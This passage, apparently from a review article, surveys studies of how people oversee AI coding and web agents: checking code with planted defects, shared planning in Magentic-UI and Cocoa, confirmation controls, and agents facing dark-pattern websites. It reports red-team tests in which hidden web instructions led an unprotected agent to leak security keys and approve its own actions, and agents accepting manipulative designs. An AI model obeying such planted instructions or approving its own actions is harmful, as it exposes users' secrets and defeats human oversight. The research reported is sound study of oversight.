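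Some did this knowingly, and one interviewee called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when they were really busy, they might not even realise they had stopped thinking. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

People could also send the agent many messages without evaluating its work. One interviewee said that even a long exchange could be mindless if they mostly typed "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". A high number of messages therefore does not show that a user is paying close attention.

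We can't tell from twelve people's memories how often such lapses happen, especially if some go unnoticed. In the experiment, the researchers knew where each mistake was.

### Six tasks with planted defects

The participants were 19 to 35 years old. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each did six short tasks, such as turning check-in scans into a list of who attended each class. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples, question the agent or reopen the list of requirements.

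Before moving on, participants had to pass a set of automatic checks. They could not see what the checks tested, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did another three. The order of the types varied between participants. Because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, participants had more reason to be suspicious than most people have at work.

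One of the silent defects was in a billing program that had to total each member's charges. Approved charges should add to the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should not count. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. If a member pays $40 and later gets a full refund, the program gives a total of $40 instead of zero.

The defect is easy to miss because the program runs normally and produces a plausible number. A participant who reruns the example supplied with the task may see nothing wrong, and testing a cancelled charge also gives the right answer. To find the defect, the participant must run a test that includes a refund or carefully read the lines that handle refunds. They must then notice that the answer is wrong, correct the code and check it again.

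### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. To measure it, the researchers asked participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

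Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). Nine of the 12 people who had the billing defect resolved it, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable program, which merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began. A different choice of defects could therefore have produced a much higher or lower average.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to resolve it. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

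*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence in an experiment with 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged AI-written assertions, statements of what must be true of a program's output. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. Written explanations did not improve their judgement overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. An agent that explains its code may therefore reassure users without helping them find its mistakes.

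Thoroughness ratings were more informative than confidence ratings. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings at the end of the task, and finding a defect may make people feel they have been thorough. The ratings also can't be used to compare people, because participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend longer or run more tests.

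Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this difference is probably repair time, since only those who found a defect had to fix it. The figures therefore don't show that another five minutes of checking would have caught the rest.

Participants who resolved a defect also went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements tracked by smart glasses and heart rate measured by a watch did not reliably predict whether a participant would catch a defect. A coding tool that treated a lack of typing as inattention could easily interrupt the users who were checking most carefully.

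### Where the checking broke down

The researchers used logs, messages and video to reconstruct how participants checked each program. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. The table shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts ended, using the billing task as an example.

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks | What this could look like in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
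| Ran only the required checks | 6 | Sees a pass and moves on |
| Checked in a general way | 23 | Reruns the supplied example or asks the agent to "check" the code |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 | Tests a cancelled charge |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | Sees a total of $40 after a full refund and accepts it |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Changes how the code handles refunds but leaves it wrong |

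In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants never produced any evidence of the defect. They resolved 26 of the 35 defects for which they did produce evidence, but only 2 of the other 36. The hardest part was therefore deciding what to test, although the people who chose good tests may also have been better at interpreting the results and fixing the defects.

Some participants left that decision to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture the intended behaviour. For example, an agent that has misunderstood refunds may write a program that ignores them and a test that counts this as correct, so the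 program will pass.

One participant who did choose a good test noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that capitalization shouldn't matter. The program failed when the participant tried input that mixed them.

Programmers outside the laboratory use similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. But one developer read and approved every line, explaining that colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

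Scientists who program often use even less specific checks. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' accounts of checking AI-written code mentioned running it to see that it worked without errors, a check the faulty billing program would pass. Another 19.4% mentioned reading the code, and only 2.8% mentioned unit tests, which each test one small part of a program.

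However, checking every line may be unrealistic. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

Participants in the experiment improved with practice or feedback, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They went beyond the required checks equally often in both rounds, about 92% of the time, but their checks exposed defects more often in the second. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and recognised it in 11 of them. In the second, they produced evidence in 20 tasks and recognised the defect in 19.

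Seeing their first-round results may have helped participants. One had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, then suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. But participants had also become more familiar with the tasks and the software, and the experiment had no comparison group that went without results. Average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

### The effect of a visible failure

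A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore trust in the agent.

The evidence for this is thin. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so one or two people could change the result considerably. The paper also reports that participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the catches in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

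The drop is also too large for fading attention to explain by itself. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9.1%. The six people in the smaller group may have been weaker programmers, or the result may partly be chance. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

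A driving experiment gives some support to the idea that renewed attention is brief. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated car that steered itself and gave them a tablet for watching videos. The analysis included 19 drivers whose car swerved strongly early in the drive. They watched the road more when the car swerved and less once it drove normally again. By the end, they were watching the road about as much as at the start, though their trust in the car took longer to recover. Unlike these drivers, who could see when the car had stopped swerving, programmers can't tell from a passing check that the agent has stopped making mistakes.

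### Programming skill and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves as better Python programmers caught more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so even the advanced group missed about two in five. With two silent defects per person, these rates correspond to about 2 of 12 tasks for the beginners, 18 of 46 for the intermediate group and 8 of 14 for the advanced group. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact rates are unreliable with so few tasks. One more catch would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%.

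Participants who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did, though with only 36 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Experience may still change how people supervise agents, even if it doesn't help them find defects. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often.

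The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of its code, and accepted the code after running the tests. An agent lets such users produce programs that they could not have written and cannot fully check. Some of the experienced developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews were in the same position when working with unfamiliar tools. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

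### Disengagement without permission prompts

Participants accepted the code after only the required checks in just 6 of the 71 tasks, the clearest form of disengagement in the experiment. The 23 general checks are harder to classify, because asking the agent to "check" its code can be a sincere attempt or a formality. In the other 14 unsuccessful attempts, participants were clearly trying to find mistakes. Participants missed most of the silent defects even though they had no permission prompts to answer. Removing prompts may still leave users more time and attention for checking.

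Habituation does not explain these results well, because participants caught more defects in the second round than in the first. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. However, the feedback between rounds may have counteracted habituation, and six tasks are too few to rule it out over months of use.

Participants missed 26 of the 36 silent defects in the first round even though the agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, so rare errors don't explain their inattention either. Rare errors may still lead people to check less at work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on why people monitor automated systems too little, cites research in which both experts and novices did this, and were more likely to when the system was highly reliable. The interviewees also described checking less after repeated success, which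 fits this explanation.

The experiment provides little evidence about overload. Participants worked on one short program at a time and chose when to move on, so they had much less to review than a developer with several agents running. They filled in a workload questionnaire after each task, but the paper gives no results from it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, so overload may cause more misses at work than in the laboratory.

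Some participants may have sensibly chosen to save effort. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study also adjusted their attention to the risk, looking at the video 27% of the time in a high-risk drive and 42% in a low-risk one. But people who knowingly skip checks should be less certain of the result, and most participants who missed a defect were confident that they had met every requirement. If they did choose to save effort, they probably underestimated the risk.

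Automation bias is consistent with how some participants took a passing check as proof that the code was correct, despite the warning that the checks were incomplete. It may also explain why some accepted output that was visibly wrong. However, people who did not know what to test, or could not interpret the result, would have behaved in much the same way. Skilled programmers caught defects more often, which suggests that knowledge matters, but the experiment cannot separate a lack of knowledge from misplaced trust. Beginners may trust the agent because they cannot judge its work.

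A single session is also too short to test Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice, although one interviewee complained that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything.

These findings about checking code may not apply to permission prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance. A developer who reads code carefully may still approve a command that deletes data, and the damage may never appear in the code.

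Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools for checking code should show users what a passing check covers, point out untested requirements, and help users design and interpret their own tests. They did not try these ideas in the experiment. In the billing task, such a tool might show the user that no test had included a refund, but the user would still have to know what the total should be.

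## Sharing the plan and the work: Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Shared control lets the user take part in the work, instead of only approving the agent's actions or reviewing its finished code. The user might name the website the agent should use, do a step the agent is bad at, or correct a list of search results before the agent uses it. This may feel less like supervision because the user contributes something the agent lacks, though that doesn't mean it improves the result.

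### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research for studying how people work with agents. The user sees a chat beside a live web browser that the system operates. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, divides the work among other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an employee who wants to book a seat on the next day's shuttle to work.

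The employee types the request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. Otherwise, it drafts a plan, a short list of steps in ordinary English. The employee can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and here supplies the correct booking link and pick-up spot. The agents start only when the employee accepts the plan. The researchers chose plain sentences because users can read and edit them, although a plan written as a program could include branches and loops.

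The employee can then watch the agent move through the booking site. If they want a different seat, they click on it in the browser, which gives them control immediately. They then tell the agent what they changed and let it continue. The agent can also hand control to the employee, for example when the site needs payment details or shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. Mozannar and colleagues told the Orchestrator to ask for help only after the other agents had tried and failed. They chose this rule through informal use because they had no data on when to interrupt someone.

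Before any action runs, a component called the action guard decides whether the employee must approve it. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs without approval, but the employee gets a prompt before any file upload because uploading always is. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since one click may open a menu and another may pay for a ticket, so a language model judges each click. If it judges well, the employee approves the final booking but not the dozens of clicks that led to it. When the action guard flags an action, the user decides whether it runs, whereas Claude Code's classifier usually sends the agent to look for another approach.

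While the agent works, the employee can start a second session, perhaps to summarise new research papers, and a marker shows which session needs attention. Mozannar and colleagues argue that running several agents can be worthwhile even if each performs worse than a person, because the user starts from partly finished tasks. The benefit is limited by how many agents one person can oversee.

After the booking is complete, the employee can open each step to see the actions and screenshots behind it, or ask the agent a follow-up question. They can also save the plan so they don't have to write the booking link and pick-up spot again next time.

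### Simulated users and real ones

In their main test of these features, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model in place of a human user. The test had 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and writing code. The model commented on the plan, answered requests for help, and gave its own answer if the agents produced none.

| Who played the user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
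|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger language model than the agents' own | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model as the agents', with a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% | 10% |

People score about 92% on the GAIA benchmark. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that light human feedback could bring agents closer to that level at a fraction of the cost of doing the work by hand. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents would probably need less help.

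The test shows that agents can use good advice, but it is weaker evidence that people would give it. Few real users have a written method for the task they delegate. The simulated user with the written plans also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, or about 29, while the total improvement over the agents working alone was about 35 questions. Much of the gain may have come from its answers rather than its guidance. It also gave away the correct answer in 6% of the cases where the agents produced one, despite instructions not to.

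Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user can step in at any time, not only when asked. But a language model standing in for a user reads every plan to the end and has no other work, so real users could easily help less.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Eleven of the 12 did not find the system unnecessarily complex, but only five wanted to use it frequently. The study shows how people used the controls but not how much the controls helped, because it had no comparison group and did not measure how many of the agents' errors people caught.

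Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, mostly to add their preferences. Many changed their minds while the agents worked, and the agents did not always adapt. People took over the browser when the agent was slow or mistaken. In one case, the agent looked up prices for the Seattle aquarium and assumed that the participant did not live in Washington State.

Participants disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more prompts than necessary, to be safe. Several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

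People given more control did not always use it. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough". The second decision may have been sensible, since a missing recipe does little harm. Three later studies tested how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's traces.

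Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded under the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to leak private security keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. Besides asking the user for approval, the protections included a sandbox and a browser that held none of the user's passwords, so the test can't show how much of the safety came from asking the user.

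### Dividing up the steps in Cocoa

Cocoa is a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent that searches for and summarises research papers. It lets users reserve steps for themselves in advance, whereas in Magentic-UI they mostly take over when something comes up. Before building Cocoa, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine doctoral students about their work. All wanted help with the literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One explained that the ideas came from the tinkering.

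Feng and colleagues illustrate the system with a fictional researcher, Nora, who is studying how agents can ask people for feedback. She highlights a question in her notes, and the agent offers several plans. She picks one and uses a switch beside each step to assign it to the agent or to herself. She gives the agent the laborious steps, such as listing topics and searching for papers, but chooses a few starting papers herself because a colleague has recommended some.

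The agent works until it reaches Nora's step, then waits for her. After each search, she can delete irrelevant papers and add ones the agent missed, and the next step uses her corrected list. Later, she thinks she could find deeper themes in the papers than the agent did, so she assigns that step to herself and reads the papers. If she rewrites a step and the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. She can let the agent run through the whole plan or have it stop after every step.

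Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa between October and December 2024 with an agent that also ran on GPT-4o, so the results are out of date as evidence of what agents can do. The 16 participants were 14 doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science or related fields. Each spent about 25 minutes using Cocoa on a question from their own research, and about as long on another question using an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent.

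Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and nobody rated it lower. The ratings for ease of use (4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat) did not differ significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improved steering without sacrificing ease of use, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a real difference. The median rating for usefulness was 3.5 for both systems.

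They did spend their time differently. With the chat, they spent 54.1% of the session reading the agent's output and 3.1% asking it to make corrections. With Cocoa, they spent 33.6% reading and 15.2% correcting output or doing steps themselves. This suggests more active oversight, though Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the corrections removed errors. The chat also had no editable plan, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the plan, the editable results or the step assignment made the difference.

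The laboratory study barely tested step assignment, Cocoa's most distinctive feature, because most participants gave every step to the agent, even those Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do any steps personally.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading, experiments and the main research idea. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another would have delegated more if the project had been at an earlier stage. These seven had chosen to come back, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Still, a short laboratory session would not have predicted how the same people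 divided the work once they had more time and a project that mattered to them.

Participants also differed on when to check the agent's work. Some stopped after each search to remove bad papers, so that mistakes would not spread to later steps. Others let the agent run on and planned to fix anything wrong afterwards. The second approach works in Cocoa because a user can rerun a step with little effort, but it would not work for a step that sends an email.

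### Where involvement helped and where it hurt

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared real users' results with a correct answer, which neither of the previous two studies did. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money or bookings were at stake. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already outdated when the study appeared, so its success rates are too, but the pattern of where people helped is more likely to last.

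Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Others could supervise the execution, by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
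|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

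The averages combine opposite effects. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second. People allowed to edit the plan could split the step, though few got the whole task right. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could fix that by supervising the execution, but not by editing the plan.

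In the alarm task, the plan was correct from the start, and people's edits made it worse. Its average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 among people who only planned, and their success rate was 20 percentage points below that of people who did nothing. The harm from editing may be slightly greater than these figures indicate, because the researchers excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

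These were the only three tasks in which involvement made a statistically significant difference to the final result. In two, involvement helped people who had access to the stage where the agent made its mistake. In the third, the agent made no mistake.

He and colleagues had expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, much as debugging does. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan and compared the answers with the plan's quality. Trust matched quality about half the time in every group. It matched 75% to 97% of the time for the three tasks that began with correct plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time for the three that began with flawed plans. Most people trusted the plan whether or not they had been able to change it. Supervising the execution didn't improve their judgement of the results either. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants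 trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at telling when its results were right.

People who helped with the planning also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who took part in both stages had a heavier workload than those who took part in neither, but their average success rate was only two percentage points higher.

The two groups of participants used plans for different purposes, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the enthusiasm for planning among Magentic-UI's users. Magentic-UI's participants mostly added preferences, which the agent had no other way of knowing. He and colleagues gave their participants complete instructions, so they had little to add, and editing the plan became a search for mistakes. People seem to be better at telling an agent what they want than at spotting what is wrong with its plan. Claude Code's users reject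 39% of plans, which would fit this explanation too.

### Confirming an action or changing it

Companies that provide software for building agents now offer several of these controls. Amazon Bedrock Agents has two. According to Amazon Web Services, user confirmation pauses the agent before it runs a particular function and passes on the function's name and details for the user to accept or reject. Return of control hands over the whole proposed call, which can then be checked, changed or refused.

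Return of control, however, sends the call to the developer's application (AWS, *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*), so the user does not necessarily get control. The developer may show the call to the user as an editable form, or have the software check it without showing it to anyone.

AWS illustrates both forms with an agent that handles employees' requests for time off. Suppose the agent is about to book Thursday when the employee meant Friday. With user confirmation, the employee has to notice the wrong date, reject the request and explain the mistake. With return of control, the application could show the date in a form for the employee to correct and submit. It could also check how much leave the employee has left, so the employee doesn't need to know. Return of control is close to the third option that four of Magentic-UI's participants asked for.

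LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, likewise lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent released in January 2025, adjusted its controls to the risk. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Each form of control depends on different knowledge.

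| Form of control | What the user decides | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a plan | What the agent should do, and in what order | What they want, and roughly how to do the task |
| Assigning steps | Who does each step | What the agent does badly and what they do better |
| Confirming an action | Whether this action goes ahead | What the action will do |
| Editing an action | The details of the action | What the correct details are |
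| Taking over | When to step in, and what to do next | What the agent has done so far, and how to do the step by hand |

Confirmation can be the hardest of these to do well, even though the user only has to say yes or no. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents it as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. To stop such an attack, the user has to recognise from a function's name and a few values that the request did not come from them. A changed digit in an account number is harder to spot than an unexpected payment to a stranger.

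An editable form lets users fix a mistake as soon as they spot it, but it doesn't make them look for mistakes. If the agent has already filled in the form, users can submit it unread as easily as they can approve an unread prompt.

### When a plan is the right place for control

A plan works well when the user already knows something that should change how the agent does the task. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it, and can correct one line of the plan to prevent a wasted search. Such a correction is more useful the longer the agent will run unattended.

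Plans are less useful when the important choices appear only during the work. Nobody can tell in advance which itineraries a travel site will offer or whether a product will be out of stock. Some of Cocoa's users preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because they needed to see the result of each step before choosing the next. The alarm example suggests that asking users to edit the plan can also do harm when the task is routine and the agent already plans it correctly.

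Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mozannar and colleagues often saw their agents do more within a step than its description covered. In He and colleagues' study, only 66.7% of tasks with top-rated plans ended correctly. A more detailed plan might narrow this gap, but it would give the user more to read, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing becomes too much work as plans grow. They suggest asking for feedback only on the steps that need it.

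In the expense report example from the beginning, the user needs control at several points. The user can say in the plan which month to cover and who should receive the report. The agent can ask whether two identical taxi receipts are duplicates only when it finds them. The user can approve the email only once the report exists, because until then there are no totals to check.

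## Watching and checking web agents

Taking over the browser or correcting a plan helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. To notice, the user usually has to either stay and watch a live view of the browser or read the trace later, when the web agent may already have placed an order or sent an email.

### Websites built to mislead

Some websites use dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or push users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as paying for something they did not want or giving away personal data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built imitations of popular shopping, social media and video sites, with one dark pattern in each of 16 tasks. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the screen of buttons and menus that a person clicks.) One site quietly added an extra item to the shopping cart. Another had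 a consent box that began "Do not leave this box unchecked if you would not like to avoid consenting".

Tang and colleagues first had six agents do the tasks without supervision. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns, although most avoided more than that, often by luck. An agent running on GPT-4o passed over a product with emotional advertising because it took the first reasonably priced item. Agents did not always avoid the patterns they recognised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in its cart but checked out anyway.

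OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. All six agents are now out of date, but the problem persisted for at least a while. *DECEPTICON*, published in December 2025, reports that every web agent it tested was highly susceptible to dark patterns. Designs that obstruct the user worked 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of agent. In control tests without dark patterns, leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks.

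### A person watching the agent

Tang and colleagues recruited 22 people to test whether supervision helps. Each person did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. The recordings showed the agent's written plan beside its browser. Letting a recording play counted as approving the agent's actions. Participants who objected could skip the task, but they could not take over and correct anything.

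The table shows how often participants avoided eight of the 16 dark patterns, and what Operator did when nobody was watching.

| What the website did | Operator without a watcher | Person alone | Person watching Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an extra item to the cart | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Made an advert look like a search result | Avoided it | 70% | 92% |
| Claimed that many people had bought a product | Avoided it | 100% | 91% |
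| Ticked a data-sharing box in advance | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Worded a data-sharing box confusingly | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
| Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Hid a data-sharing clause in the terms | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Demanded an account before allowing a comment | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |

Across all 16 tasks, the average avoidance rate was 72% for people alone and 85% for people watching Operator. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, but its figures show that the rate rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell slightly in two. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so one person can account for a difference of ten percentage points.

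Operator itself may account for much of the improvement. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns without help, so in those tasks the watcher mostly had to leave it alone. The five tasks in which it asked the user are a better test of human judgement. In those, the average avoidance rate rose from 33% for people working alone to 54% for people watching Operator. Watchers still accepted the manipulative terms nearly half the time, even though Operator had stopped to ask them.

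Participants also avoided some dark patterns without recognising them. Many skipped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That is a sensible habit, but participants lost nothing by skipping, while users at home would have to go without the subscription or purchase. Because every website contained a dark pattern, the study also couldn't measure how often such cautious users would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

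In some tasks, people who fell for the dark pattern may not have made a mistake. In one, the only way to avoid signing up for an account was to give up on posting the comment. One participant pointed out that some websites require a login to post, and a person who really wanted to comment might reasonably sign up.

### What watching costs

Participants noticed dark patterns slightly less often when they watched an agent than when they did the tasks themselves, even though the agent did the clicking for them. They reported seeing no dark pattern after 66% of the tasks they watched, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which people focus on one part of a scene and miss the rest. Four participants admitted looking only at the product the agent had chosen. One of them accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then revisited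 the website and realised that the bags might be too small.

Watching the agent was also hard work. Eight participants said they kept switching between the plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. The display showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to guess its reasons. One guessed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons took attention that participants could have used to examine the page.

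Participants also felt they had less control than they wanted. They were happy for an agent to fill in forms or hunt through settings, but they wanted to choose products and approve spending themselves. Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but by then it had already chosen one of several suitable products. One participant suggested it should offer its top three choices. The recordings probably made this complaint worse, because participants could only accept or skip what they saw. With Magentic-UI, for example, they could have clicked on a different product.

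The study has quantitative data from both conditions for only the first of these costs. Its evidence for the other two comes from interviews, so it can't show how many dark patterns people missed because they were overloaded and how many because they were looking in the wrong place.

Tang and colleagues recommend that agents pause when there are several reasonable options and show what they inspected before asking for approval. They cite Magentic-UI as a system that already lets users check an agent's work against visible evidence, and its developers have since tested how well users do this.

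### Coming back to a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI's trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first appears to use the same sessions as the Magentic-UI study described earlier, in which people ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and priced aquarium passes. This time the researchers counted how often the user and agent together ended up with a wrong result.

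They got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the section on appetizers, although its heading was visible on the screen.

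The aquarium task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old. In six of the ten wrong attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The agent made other choices that few people saw. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who realised this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. The agent also left the box for claiming Washington State residency unticked. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On a children's museum website that listed all its prices on one page,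 the same system assumed that the family did live in the state.

These errors are hard to see in the answer because the arithmetic is still right and the result looks just as plausible. Suppose an adult's day ticket costs $40, the five-year-old's costs $30, the two-year-old gets in free and the family's passes cost $300. Four visits would cost $440, so the passes save $140. If the agent guesses $20 for the child's ticket, the saving falls to $100. If every paid ticket costs $5 more at weekends and the family only goes then, the saving is $200. If the family instead gets a residents' discount of $10 on each paid ticket, the saving is only $20.

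Many participants still focused on the final answer, or looked at the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. Most of them wanted to do other things while the agent worked, so the trace would normally be a long record of events they had not seen. They found it wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to something they had missed.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

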